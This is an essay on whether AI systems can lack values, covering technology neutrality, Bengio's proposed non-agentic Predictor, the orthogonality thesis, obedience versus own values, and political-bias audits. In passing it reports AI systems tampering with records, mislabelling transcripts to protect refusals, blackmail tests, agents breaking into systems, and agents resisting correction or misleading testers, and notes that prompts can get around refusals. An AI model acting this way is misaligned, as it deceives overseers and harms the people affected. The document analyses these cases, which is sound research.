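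The obvious objection is that Enoch starts from a value judgement that selection would have given us whether or not it was true, so it is hard to see how Street could accept it as an untainted premise. But a realist can reply that her standard is too strict, because we can't show that eyesight is reliable without at some point relying on our eyes. The two sides disagree in large part about whether this comparison works. We can check one person's eyesight by touch or with instruments, though these checks also depend on the senses. It is less clear what could provide a similar check on values.

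Enoch's reply may also support less agreement between species than a realist would like. If survival is good, then the bees' readiness to kill their brothers is also connected with something good, since it presumably helps the colony survive. A realist could say that bees and people follow the same principle in different circumstances, or that the bees are right about survival and wrong about brothers. Both answers are consistent with realism, but neither gives much reason to expect a student taught by the bees to adopt our view.

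Even if moral facts exist, different teachers might disagree, because they might all have failed to find them. Agreement wouldn't prove that moral facts exist, either. If one model learned from human text and another from the library of a distant species, both might condemn cruelty to children. A realist could take this as a sign that both species had discovered a moral truth, while Street could reply that neither species would have survived if it had been cruel to its young. Agreement between today's models is even weaker evidence of moral facts, because those models learned from much of the same human writing.

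An alien teacher would still pass on values to an AI system, whether moral realism is true or values come from evolved attitudes. If realism is true and the alien has grasped the moral facts, the system could learn standards that are better than ours and not specifically human. If values come from evolved attitudes, the system would learn those of the species that taught it. It might not learn human jealousy, or perhaps the fear of death, but it would learn other priorities instead, such as those of a hive or an immortal. To learn no preferences from its training, a system would need a source that had none to pass on, such as weather data. A model trained only on barometer readings might become very good at forecasting rain, but it would learn nothing about whether anyone should mind the rain.

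## Whether a tool, a predictor or an agent can lack values

A model trained on barometer readings has no values to learn from its data, but its task also hardly requires any. It produces a number, and people decide whether to take an umbrella. Perhaps a system can lack values because it does so little, whatever it learned from. A tool does nothing until somebody uses it, a predictor works out answers, and an agent chooses actions and carries them out.

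### Tools and the people who use them

Many people think that technology is neutral until someone uses it. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) cites Noam Chomsky, who reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point about GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

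Philosophers rarely defend this neutrality thesis at length, but Joseph Pitt did in his 2014 chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argues that if an artefact had moral values in it, people could observe them, and they can't. When Pitt looks at a bridge, he sees bricks and stones, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors?" He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves them to act. On this definition, a bridge has no values, though the people who build it do.

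Pitt chose bridges because of a famous essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argued that we can judge machines and structures by their political qualities as well as their efficiency. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had low bridges built over the parkways of Long Island so that buses couldn't pass under them, which kept out poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars. If this is true, the bridges continued to give car owners an advantage, whatever later drivers intended. But historians have disputed the evidence about Moses's motives.

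Another of Winner's examples doesn't depend on anyone being prejudiced or plotting against small farmers. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that favoured large farms because only they could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Pitt could reply that the harvester's price caused the harm, and that a group of small farmers could have shared one.

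Heyndels thinks that technology can be value-laden, but he finds recent attacks on the neutrality thesis unconvincing. The philosopher Boaz Miller objects to Pitt's first premise, arguing that values in technology often work precisely because people hardly notice them. Heyndels answers that something hard to observe can still be observable. Miller also points out that a danger sign promotes safety only if it has the right physical properties, since an unreadable sign doesn't help. A defender of neutrality can agree and still say that the metal and paint do not themselves value safety.

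Heyndels instead rejects Pitt's second premise, because it treats a bridge as only a physical object. A hammer can be a bad hammer, but "bad hammer" is not a category in physics. To describe something as a hammer, we have to mention what it is for, and historians and sociologists can often establish this from documents and patterns of use. Spikes on a city bench, for example, are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and that is mostly what they do. Heyndels says an artefact embodies a moral value when its original purpose and most of its uses deserve the same moral verdict. He allows that the value may change if people start using the artefact differently.

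That last concession is relevant to the view of Johnson and Verdicchio, who think it would be strange to say that Hamas "disembedded" a value from Iron Dome by getting rockets past it. They and Heyndels agree that what an artefact does for people depends on what people do with it. They disagree mainly about whether to count its function as part of the artefact.

The neutrality thesis fits an AI system that selects its own actions less well than it fits a hammer, whose owner decides on every blow. Someone who tells an AI agent to win back a lost customer has chosen a goal, but the agent may choose whether to offer a discount, apologise or lie. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no person had picked the target. A defender of neutrality can say that the people who built and released the agents are responsible for what followed. Heyndels would agree, since he thinks that calling technology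 value-laden should remind its makers of their responsibility, but holding people responsible doesn't help predict what an agent will do next.

Pitt's demand that values be observable is also easier to meet for an agent than for a bridge. Researchers can give an agent the same choice many times, vary the details and record what it picks, as they did in the blackmail tests. These experiments won't show that the agent endorses anything in Pitt's sense, and an agent that recognises a test may mislead the researchers. But if values are systematic preferences, experiments can find them even though they can't be seen directly.

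### A system that only predicts

If choosing actions is the problem, one solution would be a system that doesn't choose any. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Like a theoretical scientist, their "Scientist AI" would form hypotheses to explain people's observations and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would have no lasting goals, and it could do nothing except compute probabilities. The team thinks either restriction alone would prevent agency, but imposes both to be safe.

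The best-developed account comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to avoid training a model to imitate people because they think it may also learn human drives such as self-preservation. Training on human approval could make this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. They therefore propose changing both the training data and the reward.

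The changed training data would separate what people say from what is true. If a drug company announces that its medicine is safe, the data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and would treat the medicine's safety as a hypothesis. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts.

The part of the system that answers questions, called the Predictor, would learn to treat the announcement as evidence. Suppose that half of all new medicines are safe, and that companies announce that a medicine is safe in 95% of cases when it is and in 60% of cases when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one is safe, given the announcement, is

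(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

The announcement has raised the probability that the medicine is safe only from 50% to 61%. A model that had learned to continue press releases would call the medicine safe almost every time. The same method should keep the Predictor from taking on human ambitions. If a manager writes that he would do anything to keep his job, the Predictor should learn something about managers without learning to write or act like one.

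The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from given starting assumptions and the data. The Predictor could answer immediately or use another learned component, the Explainer, which suggests relevant statements. For a mathematical conjecture, for instance, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each part is to be true.

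The reward must change so that training ignores what happens when people use the answers. For example, a system could be rewarded whenever its published prediction of a bank failure comes true. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure, so the system could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so it would not be rewarded for causing a panic, though it could still predict that its announcement would cause one.

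Ordinary program code would then decide whether to release an answer. This code would first ask the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withhold it if the answer would raise the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system stayed silent. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the increase is

log(0.02/0.98) − log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70.

A system would release this answer with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 0.5. People would have to choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm. Both are value judgements, much like the bank's decision about whom to refuse.

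Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To get a harmful plan past the check, a Predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers in a coordinated way. Few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. For example, if a plan needed 20 particular errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

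In practice, errors often have a common cause. If the data contain little about some hazard, the Predictor may understate it in every answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by missing data. They also specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but give no method for doing it. This could be difficult, because nearly every measurement reaches a dataset through somebody's report. The argument for the Predictor's design has not yet been tested on a working system.

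### Whether goals come back

A system that only answers questions can still have goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to select plans that promote its objectives, and notes that a system able only to answer questions could qualify. If such a system wanted more computing power, it might get it by giving engineers misleading advice. The Scientist AI proposal therefore depends less on limiting the system to answering questions than on whether its training would leave it without goals.

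Somebody also has to choose the questions. Making a virus less infectious may require much the same knowledge as making it more infectious, and the Predictor has no standard for deciding which question should be answered. A program that chose its own questions would need one. A standard of reducing its own uncertainty as much as possible wouldn't ensure that it studied the causes of cancer before the number of pebbles on a beach, as most people would want.

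The most serious objection is that people could make an agent by combining the Predictor with a short program. The program would query the Predictor for the probability that each available action would achieve some goal, then carry out the action with the highest probability. Given the goal of Russell's coffee robot, the Predictor would truthfully report that disabling people made success more likely. Unless the harm check blocked that action, the Predictor's lack of any desire for coffee would not make anyone safer.

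Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor in this way, and they intend some uses to involve an agent. They want to put the goals in program code that people can read and check, because goals that a model learns in training may be hidden in its weights. This would be an advantage, though it wouldn't remove values from the whole system.

The Predictor would still have epistemic values. It would rank well-calibrated answers above badly calibrated ones, and its starting assumptions would favour some explanations over others. If the training worked, it would be a fairly good example of the scientist in Jeffrey's reply, who reports probabilities and leaves the decisions to others. It would have no ambitions and no moral or political values of its own, but only because people or other programs supplied them.

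### Why an agent needs something to want

David Hume gave the classic argument that knowledge alone can't move anyone to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and one about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the arithmetic doesn't give him that desire. Similarly, learning that fire burns will make someone step back only if they don't want to be burnt. Hume concluded that reason can direct our desires to their objects but can't move us to act on its own.

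He also thought that desires can't be irrational in themselves. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being some way, while a desire doesn't represent anything. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Decision theory separates beliefs from values in the same way. Suppose a robot in a greenhouse believes the plants will survive with a probability of 0.9 if it waters them and 0.2 if it doesn't. In every row of this table, its beliefs are the same and dead plants are worth 0.

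| Value of living plants | Expected value of watering | Expected value of not watering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | water |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.2 | don't water |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither is better |

In the last row, the robot knows the same things as in the other rows but has no basis for a decision. It could move its arm according to a coin toss, though it would be odd to call this pursuing a goal. The first two rows show that the same knowledge can serve opposite goals, since a robot that wants the plants dead needs to understand watering just as well as one that wants them alive.

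Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along another at right angles to it. But a very simple program can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an intelligent agent whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

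Some philosophers reject Hume's view. Kant thought that reason could tell people what they ought to do and also move them to do it, whatever they wanted. If he was right, a perfectly rational machine might come to respect people without any training in ethics. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these without being rational in Kant's more demanding sense.

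If Hume and Bostrom are both right, an agent needs some values, but they needn't be human ones. Hume's argument explains why an agent must rank some outcomes above others, and the orthogonality thesis implies that its intelligence doesn't determine which ones it prefers. But Bostrom's claim is about what could exist, not about what training on human text is likely to produce.

### Heylighen and the frame problem

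Heylighen denies that intelligence and values can be separated in this way. He thinks an intelligence without learned values could not tell what is relevant, a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. His point about the number of possible chess games also applies to writing, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers.

Living things cope with their surroundings by ignoring almost everything in them. Heylighen points out that animals' senses pick out dangers and opportunities from the start, rather than presenting a neutral picture that the animal then has to sort, because evolution shaped what animals notice and what they want together. He calls values "relevance filters". In his view, language models have acquired such filters from people, because they only generate plausible next steps, and what people find plausible depends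 partly on what they find acceptable. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. Asked to maximise the production of paperclips, it won't suggest making them out of people, since hardly anything in its training text would lead to that suggestion.

This is a strong argument against an agent that tries to deduce everything from a single goal. Any workable agent needs a learned sense of which possibilities to consider, but that sense needn't be human. AlphaGo Zero faced far more sequences of moves than it could examine, and winning was enough of a value for its network to learn which ones to examine without using any human games.

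The same filter for relevance can also serve opposite goals. A doctor and a poisoner both need to know how much of a drug is fatal, and neither needs to know the colour of the bottle. Knowing what is relevant doesn't determine whether they want the patient to live.

Heylighen is more convincing on how today's language models learn. They pick up knowledge and values from the same text, and their ordinary answers do tend to reflect conventional morality. But he overstates the case when he says this text is very unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, which are common in crime novels and court records. The link between what a model knows and how it behaves is also fairly loose. Lulla and colleagues needed only a few dozen questionnaire items to make capable models behave more like manipulative people.

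At the end of his paper, Heylighen warns that AI agents able to copy themselves independently could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might compete with people for electricity. This example fits the orthogonality thesis rather well, since such agents would judge relevance by what helped them to spread. The frame problem is therefore a good reason to think that an intelligent agent must learn to value some things as means or signs of success, but not to think that these must include human welfare.

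### Values of its own, or only instructions

A developer who builds an agent therefore has to give it something to care about, at least in the sense of a stable preference. The developer can train it to have good values of its own, or to care only about conforming to an outside source, such as its user, its developer or a written set of rules. Either agent might refuse to help make a biological weapon, the first out of concern for the people who might die and the second because its instructions forbid it.

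Anthropic discusses this choice in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It sees real advantages in conformity, because an AI without values of its own seems less likely to undermine human oversight for the sake of such values, and may fit more easily into roles that limit what AI systems can do by themselves. But Anthropic gives three reasons to be wary of it.

The first is that conformity might fail. If a clever argument or an unusual situation led such an AI to stop conforming, it would have no other ethical standards to fall back on. An agent that also cared about the victims would still have a reason not to make the weapon.

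Anthropic also worries about what else a model would learn from being trained to be obedient and indifferent. The concern is reasonable, because in the experiment with cheese preferences the same examples taught two models different values. A developer who rewards a model for following orders regardless of the consequences may want it to be modest about its own judgement, but the model could instead learn that consequences don't matter.

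The third worry is that a mind that cared only about conforming would be quite unlike a human one. Anthropic points out that the space of possible minds is vast, and that people have experience with human-like minds but very little with alien ones. Anthropic would rather not go further from the familiar than it has to.

This last reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because our experience is of people with human bodies and roughly human abilities, whom others can usually restrain. We have no experience of a human-like mind that runs as thousands of copies and works much faster than we do, and people with unchecked power have often abused it. Bengio and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. They warn that human-like drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, so they want to build something much less like a person. Nobody has yet built either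 kind of system with superhuman abilities, so neither approach has a track record.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to act only on its own judgement either, because Claude might be wrong and impose its mistakes on the world. As a compromise, Anthropic tries to give Claude good values but asks it to put a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight during this period of AI development. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape correction. Anthropic admits that this approach is messier than either extreme and has some of the risks of both.

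The best case for conformity, meaning that an AI cares only about following its developers' instructions, begins with the possibility that training has gone wrong. Nobody can yet reliably verify which values a model has acquired. If they are slightly mistaken, an agent that acts on them has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them, because keeping its goals usually helps an agent achieve them. A conforming agent has no such reason, so people can correct it when they discover the mistake. Mistakes also matter more in a widely used model than in one person, because every copy of the model may make the same misjudgement at once.

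Supporters of conformity can add that no one elected an AI company to choose the ethics of a system used by millions of people. They can also point to Lynch and colleagues' experiment in which Claude models mislabelled transcripts, apparently to protect certain refusals. A more obedient model would presumably have given the correct labels and left people to decide how to use them.

But an obedient agent is only as good as whoever instructs it. In the same team's scenario about a failing company, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records to help the founder. A defender of conformity would say, sensibly, that the model should have obeyed the law, not the founder. To do that, the agent has to rank one source of instructions above another and decide what the law requires when nobody has told it. Civil servants face similar problems, because people expect them to carry out policies they voted against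 but also to refuse an order to commit a crime.

Obedience is a value in the sense used here, because an obedient agent ranks the options it has been told to choose above the others. Hume's argument applies to obedience as it does to any other motive. An agent can know that someone has told it to stop, but this won't change what it does unless it is disposed to obey, and training has to instil that disposition. Humans have this disposition too, and people praise it in some settings and condemn it in others.

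An agent that only conforms would therefore have fewer values than a person, but it would need to know a great deal about the values of others. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Rome probably doesn't want one with a 30-hour wait in an airport, even if they don't say so. To obey them sensibly, the agent has to work out what they care about. It can do this without caring about their comfort, as long as it cares about carrying out their wishes.

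## Whether answers to contested questions can be neutral

An agent that cares only about carrying out its user's wishes still has to write something when the user asks whether the state should tax inheritances. Many people would want the answer to be neutral, meaning that the answer itself doesn't favour a side. A company could make thousands of value judgements while building a model, and the model could still describe a tax dispute in terms both sides accept, just as an interpreter with strong opinions can translate a debate fairly.

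### Aim and effect

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished two kinds of neutrality. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't try to favour any of these ideas, and neutral in effect if its actions don't favour any of them, whatever it intended. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others.

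An assistant's answer can be neutral in aim without being neutral in effect. Suppose it gives everyone who asks the deadline for registering to vote. If one party's supporters are younger and move house more often, the reminder may win that party votes, although nobody intended this. An answer can also be neutral in effect but not in aim, as when a developer slips in praise for a party and readers notice and ignore it. Neutrality of aim is similar to the value-free ideal in science, since both restrict people's reasons and not the results.

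The philosopher Joseph Raz defined neutrality by how far one helps or hinders each party, and he thought neutrality could be unfair. Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* recounts Raz's example of a father who stays out of a contest between his children. The father may be neutral, but he is unfair to the weaker child. Similarly, an assistant that gave a landlord and a tenant equally brief advice about an eviction would be neutral, but it might be unfair if only the landlord could afford a lawyer.

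### Five answers to one question

A hypothetical country taxes the part of an estate above £300,000 at 40%, and 95% of estates pay nothing. Most economists who study the tax want to keep it, but most voters want to abolish it. If a user asks an AI assistant whether the state should tax inheritances, the assistant's developer has to choose which of five kinds of answer it should give.

An AI assistant could refuse to answer a question about inheritance tax, but its developer would then have to judge that inheritance tax is too political to discuss while a tax on sugar, for example, is not. Refusing also disadvantages some users more than others, because a user with an accountant in the family can ask the accountant instead.

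An AI assistant could report only facts, but its developer would still need a standard for choosing them. Suppose a family inherits £500,000 and pays 40% inheritance tax on £200,000 of it. The tax is £80,000, or 16% of the estate. Opponents of the tax will prefer to mention the 40%, and supporters the 16%. The assistant could give both figures and add that most estates pay nothing, but someone would still have to judge whether to mention that the dead person had already paid income tax on the money.

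Presenting both sides equally requires a judgement about which sides count. An answer about estate tax that gives one paragraph to keeping it and one to abolishing it leaves out people who would rather tax the heirs, or cap what anyone can inherit. Equal space also suggests that the two cases are about equally good.

If an AI assistant follows expert opinion on an inheritance tax, it will support the tax. Economists can estimate how much the tax discourages saving, but they have no special authority on whether a parent's wish to provide for a child matters more than giving children an equal start. Treating economists as the relevant experts means giving the effect on saving priority over fairness.

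If an AI system follows public opinion on an inheritance tax, it will oppose the tax. This approach counts the people who can vote now but leaves out young children and people not yet born, many of whom the tax will affect. The result may also depend on whether the pollster asked about an "inheritance tax" or a "death tax".

A developer could choose any of these answers without wanting to help either side. But deciding whether to follow the economists or the voters determines what the assistant recommends, so it is hard to call that decision neutral in effect.

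### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. They point out that the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. The political centre isn't neutral, because moderates have a position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Technical obstacles include biased training text and biased human raters. A model also chooses its words partly by chance, so even one that was neutral on average would slant some of its answers.

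An answer could be neutral even if we can't verify that it is, and engineers might be able to reduce bias in training data. The argument that silence favours the strong conflicts with Raz's example, in which the father is neutral because he stays out. Whether silence favours the strong depends on whether we compare it with leaving things alone or with a fair contest.

The point about tolerance seems right to me, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. A system committed to tolerance can't be neutral between tolerant and intolerant people, though it could still be neutral between two tolerant people who disagree about inheritance tax. Fisher and colleagues similarly say that a neutral justification for political principles may be possible if one accepts that it rests on particular values.

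They don't recommend giving up on neutrality. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks.

| Approximation | Applies to | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | one answer | The model declines to answer. | Users may go without information they need. |
| Avoidance | one answer | The model gives related information but no direct answer. | Readers may take a bare fact as an endorsement. |
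| Reasonable pluralism | one answer | The model sets out all reasonable views. | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable. |
| Output transparency | one answer | The model labels a biased answer as biased. | A labelled bias can still sway people. |
| Uniform neutrality | one system | The system treats all users and comparable topics alike. | It can't adapt to what a particular user wants. |
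| Reflective neutrality | one system | The system mirrors each user's own leaning. | It may reinforce that leaning. |
| System transparency | one system | The developer documents the system's leanings. | Documenting them doesn't remove them. |
| Neutrality through diversity | all systems | Systems with different leanings compete. | Users may get contradictory answers, and some systems may spread misinformation. |

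These do not all seem to approximate one ideal. Under uniform neutrality, a socialist and a conservative who ask the same question get the same answer. Under reflective neutrality they get different answers, because the system tells each user what they already think, which seems more like loyalty than neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how several models handled different kinds of question. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted direct answers instead, and they judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too cautious because it gave several views 69% of the time. Most people would agree that questions about slavery and torture call for direct answers, but a test of neutrality still depends on someone's judgement about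 which questions are open.

### Ranking answers without a perfect one

Even if no answer is perfectly neutral, some answers may be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues rely on this idea, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that we can often tell which of two arrangements is more just without knowing what a perfectly just one would be.

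Suppose two answers about inheritance tax both give the best arguments for keeping it and for abolishing it. One is worded in terms both sides would use, while the other calls the tax's opponents greedy. The first is more neutral because its wording is fairer and it is no worse in any other respect.

Other comparisons are harder. One answer might cover every major argument but refer throughout to a "death tax", while another uses plain terms but leaves out the argument about double taxation. Anyone who ranks or scores them has to decide how much wording matters compared with coverage. The objection therefore shows that neutrality isn't a useless standard, but it doesn't provide a single scale for measuring it.

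### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

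The ban on partisan judgements mostly requires neutrality of aim, because it concerns what developers intend. The order also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

Trump had a reasonable complaint about accuracy. One example in his executive order is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. But the order also counts using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and it names no dogma from the political right. Americans disagree about how much systemic racism there is, so a model that avoided the concept to satisfy the order would favour one side.

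The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance states the neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a technical summary of the model, help for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, but the guidance sets no minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

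The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares two drafts. The March draft named DEI and called for contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. The June draft dropped that reference but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations objected that nobody had defined the principles. They warned that an administration could use its own tests to pressure developers into serving its political aims.

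The final clause, which took effect in October, drops the ban on partisan judgements and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that had objected, said this could mean very different things to different people (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

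The Defense Department has kept both principles in its contract language. Contractors have 15 business days to respond when the department notifies them of an answer that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while one charged question included the claim that the country was "being invaded".

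Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models are about 30% less biased. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI measures objectivity against its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour. Even the reference answers its researchers wrote to illustrate those rules scored above zero for bias.

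OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the estimate would be compatible with bias in nearly 1% of the political responses.

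Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test in which models answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for similar help but took opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly.

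In a test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that asked them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the prompt may explain Claude's lead over GPT-5. The test used only single exchanges, mostly about American politics.

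Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's answers, which could bias the results. When Anthropic had GPT-5 judge a sample of the answers, the two graders agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but both could still be wrong, since models that learned from similar text may miss the same slant.

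Anthropic and OpenAI count different things as neutral. A model that eagerly agrees with every loaded question could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it treats each side the same, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying the user's view. Neither test would detect slant on topics that the test's makers had not thought to include.

### What outsiders have found

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study done before Sweden's election that autumn. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues, classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. The models didn't clearly favour any party and were often near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, which deviated considerably on migration,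 crime and gender. Fisher and colleagues would say the middle is a position too, and the Swedish middle on public health care would look left-wing in the United States.

Models gave more partisan answers in a stricter test, in which the research studio Convovo asked them to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races and told them not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%.

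The researchers asked these questions through the interface for software developers. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose when asked directly, and OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect what most people see. That is a fair point about the neutrality of ChatGPT's usual answers, but the study suggests that the models have a strong leaning despite these refusals. The studio's head, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get around the refusals.

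Parikh also found that ChatGPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. An assistant that never recommends a candidate could still influence voters by which issues it discusses.

Most audits don't use real people's accounts, so they miss another influence on answers, the chatbot's memory of a user's past conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, reports preliminary results from 160 American users. In the last days before the November midterms, they asked ChatGPT the same questions with this memory switched on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, a very small shift. It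 counts as a slight failure of uniform neutrality but a slight success for reflective neutrality. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a vote.

### Fair treatment or a hidden standpoint

The best argument for neutrality is that an assistant serves people who disagree. Anthropic argues that a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to discuss the other, fails to respect its users' independence. Librarians and civil servants serve people of every party without claiming to have no opinions, and most of us can tell when they do it badly. Some evidence suggests that political opponents can agree about whether a model is neutral. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users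 trusted them when they did.

Critics reply that calling an answer neutral hides the standpoint behind it. People who know that a newspaper is conservative can allow for that, but they may be less careful with an assistant that claims to have no politics. Perplexity, for example, claimed that its retrained model, R1 1776, was unbiased. When the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, giving both sides equal room can also mislead people by making the weaker side look better supported than it is.

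Raz's more basic objection was that a liberal state should actively promote people's good, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. Someone who took the same view of AI assistants would want them to advocate good policies, though this is riskier when a few companies decide what is good for hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their standards for balanced answers, which addresses part of the complaint about hidden standpoints but doesn't settle which questions deserve balance. Hardly anyone now wants an assistant to give both sides on whether slavery was wrong, but that was a contested political question in the United States in 1850. A developer listing contested questions today can't be sure which ones will later seem as settled.
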